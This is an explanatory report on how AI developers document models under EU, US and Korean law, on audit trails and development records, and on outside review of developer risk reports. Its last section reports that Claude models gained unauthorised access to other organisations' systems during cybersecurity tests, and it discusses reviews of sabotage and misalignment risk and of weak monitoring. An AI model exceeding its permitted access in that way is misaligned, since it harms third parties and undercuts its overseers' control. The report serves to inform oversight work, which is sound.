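Suppose the bank builds its own loan scorer on a general-purpose model and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the model's developer must give the bank, including the tasks the model is intended for, its architecture and number of parameters, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also give the bank a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Under the code, the developer should answer a request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

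The bank doesn't receive the decision rationale or the description of training. So from December 2027 it will have to explain the design choices behind its system in its own technical file, even though only the developer and the authorities will have the reasons for the most important ones. Article 25 of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply, but how much the bank learns will probably depend on how much the developer wants its business.

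Article 25 also covers cases in which a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then cooperate with that company. Under the July amendments, this includes handing over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers might well include that term in every contract.

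### The model report

The Act has further rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The code's Safety and Security Chapter covers these rules. A company that has signed this chapter must give the AI Office a "model report", normally by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, how the company developed it and how the company intends it to behave, and gives the results of risk assessments. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

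A model report covers similar subjects to a system card, but the company has to explain its release decision more fully. It must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have taken Mythos 5.2 over the higher biological threshold. An official with the model report may be better able to tell. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

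### The American frontier laws

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part.

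SB 53 explicitly allows a developer to put this information in a system card or model card, so the long cards from Anthropic and OpenAI can serve partly as legal documents. If a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk in a card, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

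Developers give the state some information that isn't published. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

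SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a wrongly rejected loan doesn't qualify. The law also doesn't require a parameter count, a description of training or reasons for design choices. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

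New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, resembles SB 53 in its thresholds and its requirement for a published framework. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

### Explaining one decision

A developer could meet all the duties described so far before the loan applicant fills in the form. To find out about the rejection itself, the applicant needs a right that applies to that particular decision.

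Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, how it had reached this result, and the dispute went through the Austrian authorities and courts for years.

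The court held that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

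This ruling suggests that fuller records may not help the applicant. If a bank used a large language model to assess the application and saved every activation, it would have about the most detailed description of the steps that anyone could produce, but by the court's standard that record would be useless as an explanation. The bank could instead resubmit the application with different incomes and report that an extra £3,000 a year would have changed the outcome. This requires only black-box access (the ability to query the model without seeing inside it), so the bank wouldn't need the technical file, the documentation form or a system card.

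Such an answer is useful because it gives the applicant something to act on, but it is a weaker account of the procedure "actually applied". Lower debts or a different job title might also have led to approval, and the bank chooses which of these to report. The statement about income could be true even if the model used income only as a proxy for something else. The court was concerned with whether a person could understand and challenge a decision, so it did not need to settle how closely the explanation should follow the model's internal computation.

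Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company can't refuse to disclose information on that ground alone. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR right is limited to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a bank whose loan officers actually weigh the score against other evidence may fall outside the rule.

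The AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of most Annex III systems, even if a human is involved. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank might answer that the system gave a risk score of 71, that its officers reject most applications above 65, and that the officer also considered a missed payment. That could satisfy the article without any explanation of how the model arrived at 71.

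It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A bank could argue that the article covers no systems until then. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant with a claim under the GDPR would probably start there.

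South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes nearer to requiring an account of how the model reached its result. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, must have a plan for explaining the final result and the main criteria behind it, and for outlining the training data. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. The criteria in a simple scoring formula are easy to list, but a company using a large neural network could reasonably argue that, given the state of the science, identifying the criteria the model really used isn't feasible. Fines under the act are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

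### A voluntary template from NIST

The United States has no federal equivalent of Annex IV. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, released NIST AI 300-1, a draft of a voluntary template for documents that developers publish. NIST intends to send the final version to the committees that write international standards. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) gives the template for models eight top-level fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance.

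These fields are close to those of the 2019 model card. The big difference is that the basic template requires only the identifying descriptors. It recommends governance and leaves the other six optional, so a document with just enough information to identify the model would conform. The draft argues that a template for every kind of organisation and model has to be flexible, and that particular industries can add stricter "profiles". A medical profile, for example, could make some optional fields compulsory.

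The draft includes two default profiles, one for datasets and one for models. The model profile is more demanding than the basic template. It requires a short description of the model and recommends filling in the fields on design, training and evaluation. The design field includes an optional item, "Explainability and Interpretability", for any efforts to make sure that people can understand how the model produces its outputs and reason about what would have changed them. A developer's description of these efforts would not show that they worked.

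The template covers models and datasets but not whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, and exclude components such as filters that check its output. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so they would count as one model, and the template would not cover the safeguards that distinguish them. If Fable blocked a user's biology question, the user could read a fully completed document and find nothing about the filter responsible. NIST excludes whole systems because practices for documenting them are less mature. That is a fair reason, although developers have been trying to document whole systems in system cards since 2022.

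### The duties beside the cards

The table compares the main legal duties with the cards that leading developers publish. The EU fines are maximums, and for large companies the maximum is the higher of the two figures.

| | Model cards and system cards | EU file for high-risk systems (not yet in force) | EU documentation of general-purpose models | California's SB 53, large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
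| Audience | The public | National authorities and notified bodies | The AI Office and national authorities on request; partly, companies building on the model | The public; some reports go only to the state |
| Timing | Usually at release | Before the system goes on the market | By the time the model goes on the market | At or before release |
| Training details | Usually short; no parameter count in the Anthropic and OpenAI cards | Methods, datasheets and computing resources | Stages, data, computation and number of parameters | None |
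| Reasons for choices | Some for release decisions, few for training | Rationale for key design choices, and trade-offs | About 200 words on training choices; release decision in the model report | Reasons for redactions and for changes to the framework |
| Test results | Most of a long card | Signed and dated reports, with test logs | Results of evaluation; more in the model report | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
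| Account of reasoning | Some analysis of traces and internals, at the developer's choice | "General logic" and aids to interpreting outputs | None | None |
| Updates | At the developer's choice | Must stay up to date | Must reflect relevant changes | New report for a substantially modified model |
| Retention | No general rule | Ten years; logs at least six months | Ten years under the code | Five years for redacted information |
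| Penalty for falsehood | None specific to cards, unless the card serves as a legal report | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, for misleading the authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |

The law adds least in the row on reasoning. Legal duties improve on the cards by requiring a record of who decided what and by penalizing false statements. But the most detailed published evidence about how a model reasons is in the Anthropic and OpenAI cards, where the companies included it voluntarily.

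The EU, Californian and South Korean duties described here do not require developers to record a model's internal reasoning, either as saved activations or as an account of the computation behind each output. New York's act, like California's, has no such requirement. None of these rules imposes a general duty to keep reasoning traces either. The EU code comes close in two places. The samples in a model report can include an agent's full sequence of steps, which may contain its written reasoning. The code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but companies can choose others.

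Regulators can sometimes ask for more after something has gone wrong. Under the July amendments on EUR-Lex, the AI Office can order certain companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Such an order could preserve reasoning traces a company had already saved, but it could not recover unsaved activations from an earlier decision.

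## What a complete development record would contain

A development record is everything a developer keeps about how it made a model, from data and code to the decisions of its staff. The developer has to decide in advance what to save, because keeping everything for a large model would take far more storage than any developer would pay for. That decision should depend on what people will want to do with the record, since a record can be complete for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

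### Complete for which purpose?

Identifying a model requires the least information. If the loan applicant complains, a regulator first needs to know which model the bank used and who made it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national databases for this purpose, listing each model's developer, size, training data, training compute and test results. They deliberately kept the list short and asked developers to confirm or update their entries only twice a year. A regulator could use such an entry to find the responsible company, but it wouldn't contain enough detail for an engineer to build anything.

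An engineer rebuilding the model would need the training text in its original order, the code, the settings and the random numbers used during training, but not the developers' reasons for choosing them. An investigator who wants to assign responsibility needs names, dates, approvals and a record of what each person knew at the time, and can usually do without the weights.

Tracing a fault requires records of the versions that went wrong as well as the one that worked. Marin, an open project that started at Stanford University in 2024, encountered two faults near the end of training a model with 32 billion weights. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that a saved copy of a maths dataset had contaminated the training data, and that the method of shuffling the data had caused a sudden shift in the model's error. The team fixed both faults and repeated the final phase, so neither would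 appear in the final recipe.

To explain why the model rejected this applicant, an analyst would start with the exact application, the version of the weights that handled it, and any instructions or documents the bank's software added. The analyst can then rerun the case with a different income or inspect the activations. The training history might also help, but only experiments can show whether it does. The analyst would still have to work out the explanation from these records.

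It also isn't clear how far back a record should go. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, faced the same problem in deciding what counts towards the cost of a model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct cost of under $6 million. That figure excluded DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful "teacher" model whose outputs helped to train DeepSeek-V3. Casper and colleagues would count teachers and discarded versions, but exempt open resources that others provide for free. This limit is sensible for a development record too. A developer that uses a public dataset can name the exact version without documenting how others made it. An investigator tracing a fault may still have to go further back, because the fault could be in the dataset.

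### The inventory

The table lists the material a developer would need to keep to serve all these purposes, roughly in the order it is created.

| Stage | What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, version and licence of each dataset; the filters and what they removed | What could the model have learned from, and what did the developers keep out? |
| Data order | The mix of sources and the sequence of training examples | What had the model seen by a given moment? |
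| Code and settings | Exact versions of code and software libraries, architecture, hardware, every change made during the run | How could someone repeat the training? |
| Random seeds | The numbers that start each random-number generator | Would a repeat begin with the same weights and the same shuffle? |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights, with whatever the training program needs to resume | When did a behaviour first appear? |
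| Rewards | Scoring code, graders' instructions, training environments, sample attempts with their scores | Which behaviour earned a high score? |
| Abandoned runs | Settings, results and the reason for stopping | What else did the developers try? |
| Tests | Full transcripts, model version, scoring rules, excluded runs | Did the model do what the published score suggests? |
| Decisions | Approvals, conditions, objections and reasons, written at the time | Who accepted which risk, and what did they know? |
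| Deployment | Dates, versions, added instructions, filters and tools | What exactly handled this application? |
| Incidents | Reports, diagnoses, fixes and withdrawals | Had this happened before, and what did the company do about it? |

Marin's data record shows how detailed the first row can be. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens. The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then removed 13.66 billion tokens from documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. It also ran about 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to use each kind of text. The list of sources, the processing code and the results of the small experiments are all public. A model can lack knowledge of a subject because the sources never covered it or because a filter removed it. The finished dataset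 looks the same in both cases, so a record of the filters helps distinguish them.

A complete record would include the random seeds, which take up only a few bytes. A random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so saving the seed preserves the model's random starting weights and the shuffling of its data. *OLMo* (2024) describes an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that was released with tools for reproducing the order of the training data and looking up which data the model was trained on at each step.

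The most important item missing from the cards is the rewards. Suppose a grader gives the model one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and −*p* for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, a guess earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever *q* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, that means any chance of being right. A one-point penalty raises the threshold to 50%, and a three-point penalty raises it to 75%. If Anthropic used a score of this kind, readers would need the values of *p* for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, not just a statement that the reward encourages honesty, to see whether a lower penalty could be why the newer model declines fewer factual questions.

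The reasons for abandoning something are easy to lose. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains that when Meta built its OPT models, the team left out some parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because they seemed to make training unstable in a smaller model. Without that explanation, a reader might assume the team objected to the content.

Reasons are also more believable when someone writes them down before the result is known. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) covers machine-learning experiments that language models run themselves, and its ledgers store the rationale for each trial before the trial starts. Each trial is then marked "kept", "discarded" or "failed_invalid", so failures remain in the record. Test records also benefit from accounting for every run. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliably hosted models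 behave, discloses each run excluded from the analysis and the reason for excluding it.

Objections are probably the item most likely to be missing, since minutes usually record what a meeting decided, but an investigator will want to know whether anyone foresaw the problem. Knowing who did what also helps. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, complains that credit for models increasingly goes to whole organisations or to enormous author lists, and so names the people who led the training recipe and the data work. An investigator could also use such a list as a starting point for working out who was to blame for a problem.

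### An audit trail for language models

Most companies already have some of this material, but in many different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's staff have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and old emails to find out which version was running and who had approved it. The researchers propose a single chronological record, in which software and people add an entry whenever something important happens.

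They argue that model cards and datasheets can't do this job because they "remain snapshots at a point in time". That is mostly right. OpenAI added to its Astra card after release, but the additions were a few more snapshots, and the card still doesn't have an entry for each change to the running system.

Software would write most of the entries. During training it would record events such as the start of a run, an evaluation or a saved checkpoint. Later it would record deployments, changes to the configuration or to who can use the system, triggered safety filters, and incidents as staff open and resolve them. People would write three other types of entry. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls under stated conditions. An attestation states that something is true, for example that the evaluation was complete.

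Every entry has the same eleven fields, plus an optional signature. Here is an invented entry for the bank's loan scorer.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| event_id | 004812 |
| timestamp | 2026-11-12T15:04:00Z |
| system | credit-release-board |
| actor | Head of model risk |
| event_type | Approval |
| model_id | loan-scorer-4.2 |
| dataset_id | applications-2019-2025-v7 |
| deployment_id | personal-loans-web |
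| details | Approved for loans up to £10,000, for three months. Reason: predicts missed payments better than version 4.1 (evaluation EV-331). One reviewer objected that the test data included few self-employed people. Condition: a loan officer must review every rejection of a self-employed applicant. |
| prev_hash | 9f2c…e1 |
| curr_hash | 41b7…0d |
| sig | The bank's digital signature |

The two hashes are short codes that link each entry to the one before, so that an auditor can detect later changes. If the applicant turns out to be self-employed and no loan officer reviewed the rejection, an investigator could search for the deployment, find this entry and establish that the bank broke its own condition. That might well win the case for the applicant, but it wouldn't explain why the model gave the application a score of 71. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that audit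 trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

They also built a small open-source program that writes such entries. An engineer can attach it to a common type of training script with a few lines of code, which shows that recording the events is feasible for a company adapting an existing model. The demonstration didn't include pre-training at the scale of a frontier model. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research whether auditors would use the entries and whether companies would behave differently because of them. How informative the "details" field is also depends on who fills it in. Even if an industry required an approval before every deployment, as they suggest, the only reason recorded in thousands of entries could be "meets requirements".

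### OPT, Olmo and Marin

A few developers have published much of their records. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that roughly matched GPT-3, together with the logbook its engineers kept during training. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the model's error rose sharply, the engineers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. At one point they switched to a simpler training method, saw progress stall and switched back. The published plan had the learning rate rising and then falling smoothly, so a reader with only the plan would be wrong about how the team trained the model.

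Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release of all the notes on the development process. Meta also released versions of the model with up to 66 billion weights directly, but gave the largest one only to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial licence meant to prevent misuse.

The logbook also takes some effort to use. *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the model, says the logbook is 114 pages long and gives dates for the training run that add up to 63 days. Susan Zhang, who worked on the model, said the run took 56 days. The explanation for the difference may well be in the logbook, but whoever wrote the page had not looked for it there.

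Ai2's Olmo 3, from late 2025, has a much fuller technical record. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that covers every stage of training, with the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 published both the text it trained on and the larger pools it selected from, including a pool of 9 trillion tokens for pre-training. Outsiders can therefore see what the team left out when it selected from the pools, but not what it had removed earlier in cleaning. The paper's opening list of released materials doesn't mention internal discussions or approvals, which an investigator would want even if an engineer didn't need them.

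Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. They note that this figure mostly covers applying the best recipe they had, and leaves out research that could have made the project much longer. Meta AI noted that the research phase can sometimes use ten times as much computing power as the final run. A record of the final run alone could therefore omit most of the work.

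Marin, now developed mostly by a nonprofit called Open Athena, comes closest to recording that work. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes another open AI project, lists what Marin means by "open": all discussions and code, the weights, the sources of all training data, and the results of successful and failed experiments. Marin records its experiments as "issues", which are public discussion threads on the code-sharing site GitHub, and promises to document its mistakes in real time.

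The Marin project finished pre-training its largest model, with 535 billion weights, on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives unusually frank reasons for the model's design. The team had 768 processors from mid-July and wanted the best model it could get by December, so it cared most about how fast each design would run on that hardware. It also preferred designs close to two earlier models that had trained without trouble. Before a big run, Marin publishes a forecast of the model's error and then shows the run live, which makes it hard for the team to claim afterwards that it expected a surprising result.

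Dial also describes a fault that would be very hard to trace without good records. In about one run in ten, at roughly one step in 10,000, a calculation split across several processors went wrong and the overall size of the weights in the output layer collapsed. The team found this by using the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and checking many plots by hand. The public issue links the symptom to its cause and fix. Google's account of the earlier 32-billion-weight model lists several failed attempts to stop sudden jumps in the error before a change of architecture worked.

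Marin's record has weaknesses too. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, one of the project's smaller models, is public on GitHub and the chat platform Discord. But an outsider would have to piece the history together from issue threads and chat messages, much like the bank searching its emails. Meta, Ai2 and Marin also released these models largely for research and further development, so their records are a poor guide to the last rows of the inventory, on deployment and incidents, where most of a bank's problems would arise.

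### How much storage it takes

The two largest items in principle are checkpoints and activations, and they differ enormously in size. For example, a model might have a trillion weights and 100 layers, with each layer passing on 16,384 activations per token and each number taking two bytes.

| Item | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 1,000 × 2 terabytes | 2,000 terabytes |
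| Training text of 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion × 4 bytes | 40 terabytes |
| Activations for one token | 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes | About 3.3 megabytes |
| Activations for a loan decision of 3,000 tokens | 3,000 × 3.3 megabytes | About 10 gigabytes |
| Activations for 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion × 3.3 megabytes | About 33 exabytes, or 33 million terabytes |

The last figure is an underestimate because it leaves out the intermediate values computed within each layer. For Marin's largest model, which has 48 layers of width 6,144, the same calculation gives about 0.6 megabytes per token and 10.6 exabytes for its 18 trillion training tokens. One checkpoint of that model takes up just over a terabyte.

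Storing checkpoints costs little enough that developers save many of them for their own convenience. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open model with 65 billion weights and 360 saved checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, these checkpoints take up about 47 terabytes. The team saved that many to lose less work when the hardware failed, which happened almost every week. A checkpoint from which training can properly resume is larger than the table shows, because it must also include the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. With the method Meta used for OPT, these add eight bytes per weight, which would bring the trillion-weight checkpoint to about 10 terabytes.

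The 33 exabytes of activations don't need to be stored, because they can be recomputed from the weights and the input. If the bank keeps the right version of the weights and the full text of the loan decision, an analyst can run the text through the model again to get the activations. Activations from training can also be recomputed, but the weights change at every step. An analyst who wants the activations from step 10,500 and has a checkpoint from step 10,000 must first repeat the 500 training steps in between.

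### How exact a replay can be

The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Large models run on processors that add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of processor, the software version and how many other users' requests the machine is handling.

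If the bank saved the model's answer as well as the application, the analyst can feed in both so that the model processes exactly the same tokens as before. The rounding differences then usually stay small, and the activations should be close enough for most analysis. There are exceptions, such as Marin's largest model, which sends each token through 8 of 384 "experts", or subnetworks. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model uses.

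Asking the model to write an answer again is not a reliable way to reproduce it. Products usually choose each token partly at random, so an analyst needs the seed and the sampling settings. Even with these, differences in rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Every later token depends on that choice, so the second answer may end up quite different from the first.

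Repeating the whole training run is hardest, because each step starts from weights that already carry the differences from earlier steps. *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, from Google, calls complete reproducibility a "formidable engineering problem" that requires control over every source of variance. Marin's software supports deterministic restarts, so an interrupted run can resume exactly as it would have continued. But the 32-billion-weight run moved from one generation of Google's processors to another partway through, so an exact repeat would probably need both. Saved checkpoints help because an engineer can replay a short stretch between two of them and check whether the result is close, without repeating months of training.

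Outsiders who can only query a model on a company's servers are worse off, because they can't hold the hardware or software version constant and may not know when the company changes either. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* reports a reliability failure on such shared servers, using a replay procedure and a pass mark of 0.99 that the researchers had set in advance. The paper also shows why a record should include the exact bytes sent to the server. An older archive held the settings passed to a piece of software instead, so the researchers couldn't check that their new requests matched the old ones byte for byte.

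### Reasons not to record everything

Cost is the most obvious objection. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns about storage, slower development, the work of connecting many different tools, and the expertise needed to interpret complex logs. Storage is the least serious of these as long as developers leave out the activations. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 1,000 checkpoints of the trillion-weight model would cost $40,000 a month, while storing its training activations would cost over $650 million. Labour is a more serious problem, because Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to produce millions of entries, which nobody can read without tools to summarise and search them. A small company could reasonably keep its code, settings, data versions and decisions in full, save only a few checkpoints, and recompute activations when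 investigating a case.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a complete record would tell a competitor how to build the model. But a developer can keep a record without publishing it. McKernon and colleagues wanted even their short registry entries to be "pragmatically confidential". Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could share a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless fields, so that an auditor elsewhere can confirm that the entry exists and hasn't changed. This only partly solves the problem, because someone trustworthy eventually has to read the entry itself. Contracts may also restrict what data a developer can show others. Feuer notes that some newer AI companies buy closed datasets for reinforcement learning from brokers.

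Even if the record is confidential, employees who expect a court to read their objections may stop putting them in writing, and the record would lose some of its most valuable entries. Requiring approvers to state in every approval whether anyone objected would help a little, because they would have to write something false to hide a dispute.

Personal data creates a more direct conflict between purposes. Training text contains names and private details, and a loan scorer's logs contain people's debts and incomes. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of raw text where possible, and storing a hash in place of sensitive content. A hash of a loan application lets the bank prove later that a given document is the one the model received. But the bank can't recover the application from the hash or run the hash through the model, so it can't use the hash to explain the decision.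 It would do better to keep the application in a separate store, with strict access and a deletion date that leaves time for complaints. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for watching employees.

Finally, a complete record could help someone misuse the model. With the weights and training code, a person could train the safeguards out, and transcripts of tests on biological weapons may contain dangerous instructions. Developers can reduce much of this risk by setting different access rules for different parts of the record, as Meta did with OPT. Anyone could read the logbook's account of how the engineers dealt with a failing run, but only approved researchers could get the largest model. Readers without its weights couldn't rerun any of its answers.

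## Checking a record: errors, redactions and outside review

A developer could keep everything in the inventory and still mislead its readers, because someone might have written down a wrong figure, missed an event, edited an entry afterwards or locked the whole record away. A record is accurate if its entries match what happened, complete if it includes everything its purpose requires, and unaltered if its entries remain as their authors wrote them. It also has to be open to someone able to check it. A record can have any three of these properties without the fourth.

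### Four ways to fail

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A simple counting mistake can cause an error like this, without any tampering or secrecy. METR also objected to the sample size, and a single answer matters more in a small sample. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, but called the report's evidence inadequate.

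A record can also be accurate but incomplete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Readers of the July announcement could not have known that an incident was missing. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

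Developers sometimes alter a record to correct it. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic noted in the changelog of the Claude Fable 5 system card that it had changed the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The correction made the card more accurate, but a hospital that read the card before that date would have seen the old rating. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Someone comparing an uncorrected copy of the card with that report would see "low" in both and miss the change.

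Reviewers also need old versions of a record. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A reader with only the March version couldn't tell whether a criticism in the earlier review was mistaken or whether Anthropic had since addressed it.

Even a perfect record is of little use to outsiders unless they can both see it and interpret it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let expert evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

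### What METR saw and what the public saw

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October and was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

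Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The public still couldn't check all of it, because Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published a much deeper investigation that the public was even less able to check. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The investigators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3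 would not have surprised them. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic had already published its own estimate of the speed-up in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that estimate. The table includes both versions alongside the evidence from METR's investigation.

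| Subject | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Scores for released and unreleased models | METR's estimate that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Training | Internal measurements, and estimates of progress in algorithms | That METR had seen such evidence |
| Future progress | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for a future model | METR's broad conclusions |
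| Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up | Just below 2, with a remark that exceeding 2 "seems plausible" | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Split of computing power between safety and capabilities | Too little to reach a conclusion, because Anthropic dropped the planned check | That Anthropic had dropped it |

The row on Anthropic's estimate best shows what difference the access made. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

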